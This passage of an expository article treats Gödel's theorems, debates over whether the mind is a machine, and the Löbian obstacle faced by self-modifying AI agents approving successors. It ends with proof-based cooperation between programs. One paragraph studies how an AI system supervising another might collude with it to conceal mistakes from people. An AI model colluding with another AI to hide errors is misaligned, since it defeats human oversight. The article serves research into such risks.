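Koellner makes these arguments precise in EAT, epistemic arithmetic with a truth predicate. Kφ now means "φ is absolutely provable". The truth predicate obeys Tarski's principles. For example, "φ or ψ" is true exactly when φ is true or ψ is true. The predicate is *typed*, meaning that it applies only to sentences that do not contain it, which avoids the liar paradox.

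Stating the disjunction requires the truth predicate because the operator K alone cannot express general claims such as "some true sentence is not absolutely provable". In EAT, one can express that a sentence x is not absolutely provable by writing that the sentence formed by putting K in front of x is not true.

Reinhardt showed in 1986 that EAT proves Gödel's disjunction. He also proved two theorems about any theory S that includes EA and any formula F(x) with one free variable:

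- If S proves K(F(⌜φ⌝) → φ) for every sentence φ, then there is a sentence ψ for which S proves Kψ and K¬F(⌜ψ⌝).
- If S proves K(Kφ → F(⌜φ⌝)) for every sentence φ, then S proves K¬K(Con(F)), where Con(F) states that F is consistent.

The theorem about Kψ means that someone who knows that F is reliable also knows a truth that F leaves out. To see why, let ψ be a sentence equivalent to ¬F(⌜ψ⌝). If F(⌜ψ⌝) held, ψ would be true because F is reliable, so F(⌜ψ⌝) would be false. Therefore ¬F(⌜ψ⌝) holds, and so does ψ. The theorem about Con(F) means that someone who knows that F includes everything she can know cannot know that F is consistent.

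EAT does not settle whether mechanism is correct. By Reinhardt's and Carlson's theorems, EAT remains consistent if we add mechanism, or even the claim that the mathematician knows that mechanism is correct, so EAT cannot prove that the mind surpasses every machine. Koellner thinks EAT seems to cover all the assumptions behind Lucas's argument and the similar one that the physicist Roger Penrose defended in 1989.

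EAT cannot prove mechanism either. If we read Kφ as simply "φ", all the axioms of EAT remain true, but every arithmetical truth counts as absolutely provable, so there are no absolutely undecidable sentences. No program can list all of these truths without also listing falsehoods, so mechanism fails under this reading. EAT therefore proves the disjunction but cannot prove or refute either half.

### Penrose's new argument

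Penrose also concluded that consciousness must arise from quantum processes, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he gave a new argument against mechanism that avoids the usual objection to Lucas. It requires a person to know only that whatever they can prove is true, not that any particular system is consistent.

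Let "I am F" mean that the system F proves exactly what I can prove, and let F′ be F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. Stern's reconstruction of the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that I am F. Whatever I can prove is true, so F is sound.
2. F′ is then sound too, because its extra axiom is true.
3. The Gödel sentence of F′, G(F′), is therefore true, and F′ does not prove it.
4. So F does not prove "if I am F, then G(F′)". If it did, F′ would prove G(F′).
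5. But I have just proved "if I am F, then G(F′)" in steps 1 to 3.
6. If I am F, then F proves it too, which contradicts step 4. So I am not F.

Since F could be any system, it seems to follow that I am not a machine.

The argument runs into the knower paradox at step 5. Steps 1 to 3 rely on factivity, and step 5 applies necessitation to the result by inferring that I can prove what I have just derived. "I can prove" must be a predicate here, because "I am F" is about all sentences at once. By Montague's theorem, a predicate of this kind with both factivity and necessitation leads to a contradiction. Penrose's assumptions are therefore inconsistent, and imply both that he is not a machine and that he is one.

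Stern notes that restricting the two principles to arithmetical sentences would block the argument, since "I am F" is not arithmetical. Restricting them instead to sentences that cause no paradox would require a program that can pick out those sentences, because the argument supposes that I am a formal system. Stern finds that no program can do this under the promising definitions of such sentences.

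Penrose also speaks of truth, so one can try to state his assumptions with a truth predicate. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*, finds that the argument seems to need unrestricted predicates for both truth and knowability, which would make its premises inconsistent. Stern shows that step 2 then needs the first two of these principles about truth, and step 3 needs the last:

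- If φ, then φ is true.
- Whatever follows by modus ponens from true sentences is true.
- An arithmetical sentence φ is true if and only if φ.

These principles are inconsistent even without any assumptions about knowledge. Let L be the liar sentence, with L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝). If L were true, ¬L would hold, and so ¬L would also be true. Applying modus ponens to L and ¬L would then make 0 = S0 true, which it is not. So L is not true. But that is equivalent to L, so L is true, which is a contradiction.

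### Type-free truth

Gödel hoped that solving the paradoxes would lead to a proof that the mind is not a machine. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, examines Penrose's new argument in a system called DTK. Its truth predicate is *type-free*, meaning that it also applies to sentences that contain it. DTK extends a theory of truth by Solomon Feferman that marks some sentences as *determinate*, including every arithmetical sentence but not the liar sentence.

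Corradini and Galvan (2024), in *A Note on Gödel’s First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, explain how DTK prevents paradox. DTK allows the equivalence between φ and "φ is true" only for determinate sentences. It also restricts necessitation, so that one can infer from a proof of φ that φ is absolutely provable only if DTK also proves that φ is determinate.

These rules block Penrose's argument. If "I am F" covers every sentence in the language of DTK, it is not determinate, so the rules do not allow step 5. If it covers only arithmetical sentences, it is determinate, but step 6 fails because "If I am F, then G(F′)" mentions what I can prove and so is not arithmetical. The assumption that F and I prove the same arithmetical sentences does not imply that F proves this one.

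Koellner reports five results:

- DTK proves Gödel's disjunction.
- Penrose's new argument is invalid in DTK.
- DTK cannot prove or refute either half of the disjunction.
- This remains so under stronger principles for absolute provability.
- There are reasons to believe that no plausible change to the theory of truth would help.

The result about the two halves assumes that DTK is correct about arithmetic. The last item is not a theorem because nobody can survey every possible theory of truth.

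Corradini and Galvan argue that DTK still reveals a difference between minds and machines. They state that if F proves exactly the arithmetical sentences that humans can know, then humans can know some determinate sentence outside arithmetic that F cannot prove. Even if this is right, it does not settle whether a machine could match the mind in arithmetic, which is the question in Gödel's disjunction.

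They also claim that if F proves an arithmetical sentence that humans cannot know, then humans cannot know that F is consistent. The machine M from the arithmetical Gettier case, which adds ¬Con(PA) to PA, is a counterexample. M proves ¬Con(PA), which nobody can know because it is false, but we can know that M is consistent because we know that PA is. Their proof assumes that a consistent system proves only true arithmetical sentences. The claim holds if we replace "consistent" with "sound".

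### Stern's proof from the liar

Stern (2018), in *Proving that the Mind Is Not a Machine?*, responds to Koellner with a different theory of truth, KF, which describes Kripke's construction in classical logic. His proof needs three principles:

- Whatever is absolutely provable is true.
- If "φ or ψ" is true, then φ is true or ψ is true.
- If φ is true, then φ.

Stern also assumes that every machine reasons in classical logic. With L as the liar sentence again, the proof is short:

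1. Suppose that F proves exactly the absolutely provable sentences.
2. F proves L ∨ ¬L, because it is a tautology. So L ∨ ¬L is absolutely provable, and therefore true.
3. It follows that L is true or ¬L is true.
4. If L is true, then ¬L, because L is equivalent to "L is not true". If ¬L is true, then ¬L as well. So ¬L holds either way.
5. But ¬L implies that L is true, and therefore L. This is a contradiction, so there is no such F.

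The conclusion follows from these assumptions, but it gives little support to Lucas or Penrose, who wanted to show that the mind can prove something a given machine cannot. The proof instead finds a sentence, L ∨ ¬L, that every classical machine can prove but the mind cannot know, because that sentence is not true in KF. The proof also does not apply to a machine that reasons in K3, where excluded middle can fail. Koellner's version of mechanism allows such machines, because it requires only that some program list the right sentences.

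Stern acknowledges that KF proves that the mind is not a machine but cannot prove that this conclusion is *true*. He appeals to Tim Maudlin, who defends KF and holds that one may assert some sentences that are not true. In his paper on Penrose, however, Stern finds an argument of this kind unconvincing because it relies on a pathological feature of the theory of truth.

*关于心灵、机器与真理的模态论证* (薄, 2023), a Chinese paper on modal arguments about minds, machines and truth, reports that Koellner showed that one of Stern's arguments is invalid. It argues that Stern's improved version also fails, and attributes both failures to the lack of a clear concept of absolute provability.

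### Is mechanism precise enough to refute?

Shapiro argued in 1998 that nobody had offered a plausible version of mechanism that was precise enough for the incompleteness theorems to refute. He blamed the many idealisations involved in applying the theorems to humans and machines. Real mathematicians make mistakes and eventually die, so any such argument depends on which of their limitations we remove. The axioms of EAT remove many of them and imply that the mind knows every logically valid sentence, although Koellner points out that most of these sentences contain more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe.

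Kashtan (2020), in *Diagonal Anti-Mechanist Arguments*, replies that this should not comfort mechanists, who should want to resist the argument "by virtue of being right, not by the vice of being vague". He therefore proposes a sharper version of mechanism, stated in terms of whether sets of mental representations are computable. He also points out that scientists in any field must idealise to some extent to separate the phenomenon they want to explain from the raw data. This is a good reason to look for a more precise thesis, but it does not show that only one way of idealising a mathematician is correct.

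Koellner shares some of Shapiro's doubts and says he grants the strong axioms for K only to make his opponents' task easier. His criticism of Lucas and Penrose does not depend on whether such an idealised mind makes sense, because their arguments fail even if it does. Gödel's disjunction is more vulnerable to these doubts. If there is no definite set of absolutely provable sentences, EAT's proof of the disjunction shows what follows from certain axioms about K but does not establish a fact about the human mind.

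## Machines that must trust their own proofs

A mathematician can go on using methods she cannot prove sound, but a machine that builds its own replacement may not be able to. Suppose the machine acts only after proving that the action is safe. Building a successor is also an action, and the successor will do whatever it proves to be safe, so the original machine must decide in advance whether the successor's proofs are reliable. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies machines that approve successors very similar to themselves, which approve similar successors in turn. The paper calls these machines "tiling" agents because the design repeats like a pattern of tiles.

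### The successor problem

Let machine A and its successor B both use the theory T, which contains PA, and let □ stand for provability in T. B takes an action b only if T proves the sentence safe(b). A would like to reason as follows:

1. If B takes action b, then □safe(b).
2. If □safe(b), then safe(b).
3. So if B takes action b, then b is safe.

A can prove line 1 by reading B's program. Line 2 is the reflection principle for safe(b). By Löb's theorem, T proves line 2 only if T also proves safe(b). If T proved line 2 for every action, it would prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle*.

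A could avoid the obstacle by limiting B to a list of actions that A has already proved safe. But B would then be of little use, because A needs a successor to handle situations that A has not worked through. As LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains, the obstacle arises when all the machines share the same axioms and trust requires a formal proof that a later machine's conclusions will be true. Most ways around it change the axioms or require something weaker than proof.

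### Weaker successors

One way is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be PA, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus all the reflection principles for Tₙ. A machine that uses T₅ can prove line 2 for a successor that uses T₄, because Löb's theorem restricts only what a theory proves about its own proofs. That successor can approve one that uses T₃, and so on.

The series ends at T₀, which cannot approve another machine that uses T₀. Each generation also reasons with a weaker theory than its parent, although self-modification is usually meant to improve the machine. A machine could start with the union of all the Tₙ and put off choosing n, and so the number of generations, until it builds its first successor. But every decreasing series of ordinals is finite, so the generations would end even if the theories were indexed by larger ordinals.

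The amount of trust a machine needs depends on what "safe" means. If safe(b) means that a mechanical test will find nothing wrong at any later moment, B's proof is reliable as long as B's theory is consistent, as with Goldbach's conjecture. Consistency is not enough if safe(b) means that b will eventually achieve some goal.

### Adding reflection principles

A machine can also move to stronger theories. In 1939 Alan Turing studied series of theories that start with one such as PA, where each new theory adds the statement that the previous one is consistent. Stage ω combines all the finite stages, stage ω + 1 adds the consistency of stage ω, and the series continues through the ordinals that programs can describe. Feferman studied similar series with stronger reflection principles in 1962.

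The *implicit commitment thesis* gives a philosophical reason for such steps. In Walter Dean's 2014 formulation, anyone who accepts the axioms of a mathematical theory is thereby committed to further statements that the axioms do not settle. The usual argument is that it would be perverse to accept some axioms but not what one can prove from them.

*In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer, 2022) finds this argument suggestive but imprecise. Brauer also avoids arguing that the axioms are true and that proofs preserve truth, since this would shift the question to which theory of truth we should accept. His version of the thesis is that if you are mathematically certain of a theory under a fixed description of its axioms and rules, you are in a position to be certain of its reflection principles.

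Dean objects that some views of mathematics justify one theory and nothing stronger. His examples are William Tait's account of finitism and Daniel Isaacson's view that PA has a special epistemic status. Brauer replies that the thesis does not apply to Tait's finitist, who has no description of the theory that he can recognise as a list of what he accepts. Brauer concedes that Isaacson's view defeats the general thesis, but argues that a slightly weaker one still holds and is all we need for reasoners like us.

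Brauer's requirement of a recognisable description causes trouble for a machine that has a correct description of everything it accepts and recognises it as such. By Löb's theorem, the machine cannot consistently accept all the reflection principles for that description. It can add the reflection principles for its old theory, but then the description no longer covers everything it accepts. People who extend PA in this way are in the same position, except that nobody has a complete description of what they would accept.

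Climbing the series does let a machine prove more. Turing showed that for every true claim that all numbers pass some mechanical test P, a suitable version of his series proves the claim at stage ω + 1. His proof exploits the freedom to choose the program that lists the axioms of stage ω:

1. The program tries P on 0, 1, 2 and so on while it lists the axioms. If it ever finds a number that fails, it adds the axioms of stage ω + 1 to stage ω.
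2. In that case, stage ω would prove its own consistency, so it would be inconsistent.
3. Stage ω + 1 has an axiom stating that stage ω is consistent. It can follow this reasoning, so it proves that no number fails.

If every number passes P, the program lists an ordinary stage ω, but we can only know that it does if we already know that every number passes. Feferman showed that his stronger series can prove every true arithmetical sentence, but it has the same drawback because no program can pick out the right versions of the series. Moving to a higher stage also doesn't solve the successor problem, since a machine at any stage can approve successors at lower stages but not one at its own stage.

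### Weak theories that prove their own consistency

The second incompleteness theorem applies only to theories with enough arithmetic, and Dan Willard has constructed theories that have too little. In a 2001 paper, he replaced addition and multiplication with subtraction and division, which never produce a number larger than the one they start from. His theories can still express facts about sums and products. For example, "x + y = z" becomes "z is at least x, and z − x = y". But they do not prove that every two numbers have a product.

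Such a theory can prove its own consistency for *semantic tableaux*, a method that proves a claim without previously proved lemmas, by showing that every attempt to describe a counterexample fails. If the theory also does not prove that every two numbers have a sum, it can prove its consistency for ordinary proofs, which use modus ponens.

A machine that used one of Willard's self-verifying theories would be unable to prove some basic facts about addition and multiplication. The theory's proof of its own consistency would also give a doubter no evidence, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency. We believe Willard's theories are consistent because he proved it using stronger mathematics than they contain.

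### Trust in probabilities

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues dropped the requirement of proof. Their algorithm assigns a probability to every sentence and revises these probabilities each day. It treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market and sets them so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount of money.

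An algorithm of this kind comes to trust PA up to any given length of proof. For any computable function f, the probability it assigns on day n to "PA has no contradiction shorter than f(n) symbols" approaches 1 as n grows. It also comes to trust its own later judgements. If it conditions today on its probability for φ being above 90% on some later day, its present probability for φ will be roughly 90% or more.

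Neither result conflicts with Löb's theorem, because the algorithm does not prove that its later judgements are correct. Its probability for the full statement that PA is consistent converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. A machine could use such an algorithm to expect that its successor will usually be right, but the guarantees apply only in the limit, with no bound on how long the probabilities take to become reliable. The algorithm is also far too slow to run in practice.

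### Consistency as a series of claims

Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, denies that there is an obstacle to proving one's own consistency. He accepts that PA cannot prove Con(PA), the single sentence "no number encodes a proof of 0 = S0". But he argues that consistency, as David Hilbert understood it, is a series of claims about actual derivations: 0 does not encode such a proof, 1 does not, 2 does not, and so on. Artemov regards Con(PA) as stronger than consistency because, unlike the series, it also rules out a "proof" encoded by one of the extra numbers that PA cannot exclude.

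PA proves each claim in the series, but Artemov agrees that this is not enough, since PA must also establish that it can prove them all. He asks for a *selector proof*, which consists of a computable function s, the selector, and a proof in PA that

for every x, s(x) encodes a proof in PA of "x does not encode a proof of 0 = S0".

Given a derivation D, his selector builds its proof in these steps:

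1. Join all the lines of D into one sentence, D\*. The derivation itself shows how to prove D\*.
2. Choose a partial truth predicate Trueₙ of high enough rank to cover D\*. PA proves that D\* satisfies it.
3. PA also proves that 0 = S0 does not satisfy Trueₙ. So 0 = S0 is not a line of D.

PA can prove that this procedure works for every D. The argument first appeared in *The Provability of Consistency* (2019), where Artemov compared it with the *ω-rule*, which infers "for every x, φ(x)" from the infinitely many premises φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), .... His proof provides all the premises, but PA does not have the rule.

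The best argument for accepting selector proofs is that mathematicians already use them. *Complete induction* is the principle that if a property holds of a number whenever it holds of all smaller numbers, then it holds of every number. No single sentence of PA can express this for all formulas, so the textbook proof is a recipe that turns any formula into a proof of the principle for that formula.

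However, there is also a trivial selector. Given x, it checks whether x encodes a proof of 0 = S0. If not, it writes the check out as a proof. If so, it uses explosion to derive "x does not encode a proof of 0 = S0" from the contradiction. PA can prove that this selector works too. Artemov describes it but excludes it because its proof would be a fake if x did encode a proof of 0 = S0.

Grobner's *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2026) shows that a trivial selector exists for every theory with a modest amount of arithmetic. It also extends the more informative kind to many other theories, including the standard set theory ZF. This second kind of selector collects the finitely many axioms that D uses and relies on a proof that they are consistent. Grobner places such proofs between separate checks of each number and a proof of Con(T), and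 does not think they challenge Gödel's theorem.

The two selectors rely on different reasons, but PA proves the same form of statement about each, and that statement is weak. Suppose PA has a selector proof that every number passes a mechanical test Q. If some number x failed, PA could prove this by checking, and the selector would supply a proof that x passes, so PA would be inconsistent. PA can carry out this argument itself, so it proves "if PA is consistent, every number passes Q". Let Q be the test "x does not encode a proof of 0 = S0". The statement then becomes "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent", which PA can prove without contradicting Gödel's theorem.

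The same argument shows that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), a result Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire found independently in 2019. If PA had such a proof, it would prove that Con(PA) implies the consistency of PA + Con(PA), so PA + Con(PA) would prove its own consistency.

A common objection to any such proof is that an inconsistent theory could prove its own consistency too. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, replies that a consistency proof starts as an ordinary mathematical argument, which would fail if the theory were inconsistent. The formal version only confirms that the argument uses no further axioms. This is a reasonable account of what he has done, but the argument assumes the axioms in D when it proves D\*, so it can persuade only someone who already accepts PA. Artemov acknowledged in 2024 that the value of such a proof depends on how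 much we trust the theory.

He also claims in the 2026 paper that his results remove apparent logical barriers to self-verifying artificial intelligence. Those results do not solve the successor problem. If B gives A a particular proof of safe(b), A can check the proof and then prove safe(b) itself, as explicit reflection already allows. To approve B before B has produced any proofs, A needs the reflection principle for all proofs at once.

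### Programs that cooperate by proof

Löb's theorem can also help a machine. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so ordinary game theory predicts that both will defect.

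The prediction changes if the players are programs that can read each other's code. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither gains by submitting a different one. But cooperation fails if the programs differ by a single character, even if they behave identically.

In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues, who included Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, replaced the comparison of code with a search for proofs. Suppose that program X cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and that program Y follows the same rule but has different code. Let p be "X cooperates with Y" and q be "Y cooperates with X". PA proves each of these lines:

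1. p ↔ □q and q ↔ □p, from the two programs.
2. □(p ∧ q) → (□p ∧ □q), because a proof of both sentences gives a proof of each.
3. □(p ∧ q) → (p ∧ q), from lines 1 and 2.
4. p ∧ q, from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

Both programs therefore cooperate. In the successor problem, Löb's theorem prevented A from proving a reflection principle for actions it had not checked. Here the reflection principle in line 3 follows from how the programs are defined, so Löb's theorem gives a proof that they cooperate. X also cannot be exploited, because it cooperates only when PA proves that its opponent will, and PA is sound.

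X cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could gain by defecting. Bárász and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. If the opponent is X, the second proof must show that PA does *not* prove some sentence. PA cannot prove this about itself if it is consistent, so PrudentBot uses PA + Con(PA), the next theory in Turing's series, for the second proof.

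### Bounded proofs

X may search forever for a proof that does not exist. In 2019 Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let φ[k] be a statement about the number k. Suppose PA proves that for every k above some threshold, if φ[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, then φ[k] is true. By Critch's theorem, φ[k] then has a proof of at most k symbols for every sufficiently large k.

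In 2022, Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell applied Critch's theorem to DupocBot(k), a program that defects unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates. Let φ[k] be the statement "DupocBot(k) cooperates with itself". If φ[k] has a short enough proof, DupocBot(k) finds it and cooperates, so φ[k] is true. The theorem then implies that two copies of the program cooperate once k is large enough.

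DupocBot can prove that it will cooperate without an endless regress of proofs about its own proofs. The Löbian argument refers to the limit k without listing proofs of that length, and writing k takes only about log k symbols. The argument therefore grows much more slowly than k and fits within the limit once k is large enough. The theorem requires that the system can verify its own proofs with a reasonable amount of work. Critch assumed that this work grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues show that a polynomial bound is enough and prove one for their own system.

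In a November 2026 paper, Duclaux and colleagues also answered several questions that Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open. One concerned DupocBot's opposite, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. The paper uses PA with two extra constants for the actions, and an axiom that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the constants turns any proof into another proof of the same length and turns DupocBot into CupodBot. So when the two programs meet, they must take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the value of k.

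They also correct a claim by Critch and his co-authors that a program called DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and it does so against every opponent once k is large enough. A proof that DIMCID defects would also show that it does not cooperate. The conditional would then be provable, because its "if" part is false, and DIMCID would defect. Since a proof of its defection would make it defect, the bounded version of Löb's theorem implies that it does.

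Some pairings remain unsettled because they depend on whether a system has short proofs of limited forms of its own consistency. CupodTrollBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent is CupodBot, so it cooperates with DupocBot because its search for that proof fails. For DupocBot to cooperate in return, it would have to prove within k symbols that a search through proofs of up to k symbols fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that this would also give a proof, about k symbols long, that the system has no proof of a contradiction within about k symbols. The system can prove that statement by checking finitely many proofs, but nobody knows whether a proof as short as about k symbols exists. Of the 78 pairings in their main collection of programs, they settle 69 and describe how the other nine depend on questions of this kind.

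Duclaux and colleagues are interested in cooperation because it can be harmful. If one AI system supervises another, the two might cooperate by concealing mistakes from people. They therefore also tested eight programs that receive signals with only partial information about their opponents, in simulated populations where more successful programs become more common. Greater transparency made cooperation more frequent, often abruptly. In one setting, every population ended in mutual defection when the signals removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent, and every population cooperated at 48%. These figures depend on the choice of programs and on an assumption about the unsettled pairings, so we can't use them to determine how much information real AI systems would need.

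### Do the theorems limit language models?

In *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, Majumdar (2026) claims that these theorems permanently limit language models and other generative systems. He represents each system's reasoning by a formal theory, and larger systems by theories that include the smaller ones. The incompleteness theorems apply to every theory in the series that is consistent, contains enough arithmetic, and has theorems that a program can list. But the assumption that a language model reasons in such a theory needs defending.

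The theorems require a fixed, recursively enumerable theory that contains arithmetic and is closed under logical deduction. A model with fixed settings and no random choices nearly meets the requirement of being fixed and recursively enumerable, because a program can list every sentence the model would assert in reply to some prompt, though retraining changes the list. But the list is not closed under deduction. If the model's inputs and outputs have a maximum length, the list is finite, so it cannot contain all the logical consequences of its sentences or all the axioms of Peano arithmetic.

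One could instead consider every sentence that follows from the model's assertions. But if the model ever asserts both a sentence and its negation in reply to different prompts, every sentence follows, and we then learn nothing useful from the second incompleteness theorem or Löb's theorem.

Majumdar also argues that the gains from expanding such systems must eventually shrink towards zero. He assumes that a larger system can solve every task that a smaller one can, and measures ability as the share of a fixed collection of tasks that a system can solve. Since this share never falls and cannot exceed 100%, its increases must eventually approach zero. The argument does not depend on formal logic, and it does not establish when the gains will become small or what share the systems will reach.

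No program, including a language model, can correctly answer every question of the form "does program n halt?" This limit does not depend on any assumptions about logical closure. But it applies to every program, so it cannot explain any particular failure of a language model.

The incompleteness theorems apply more directly when a model works with a proof checker. Language models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of Lean in which Duclaux and colleagues checked their results. The sentences that Lean could accept from a fixed set of axioms form a recursively enumerable theory that is closed under logical deduction and contains arithmetic. If that theory is consistent, no model, however capable, can get Lean to accept a proof of the theory's consistency from those axioms. This is a limit of the axioms, and people can add new ones.

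Current self-improving systems mostly avoid the Löbian obstacle because they do not require proofs. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues describe coding agents that edit their own code and favour the versions that score best on software engineering tests. They find that a high score does not reliably show which version will produce better successors. Without a proof requirement, such agents can approve a successor as strong as themselves but have no guarantee that it will be an improvement.
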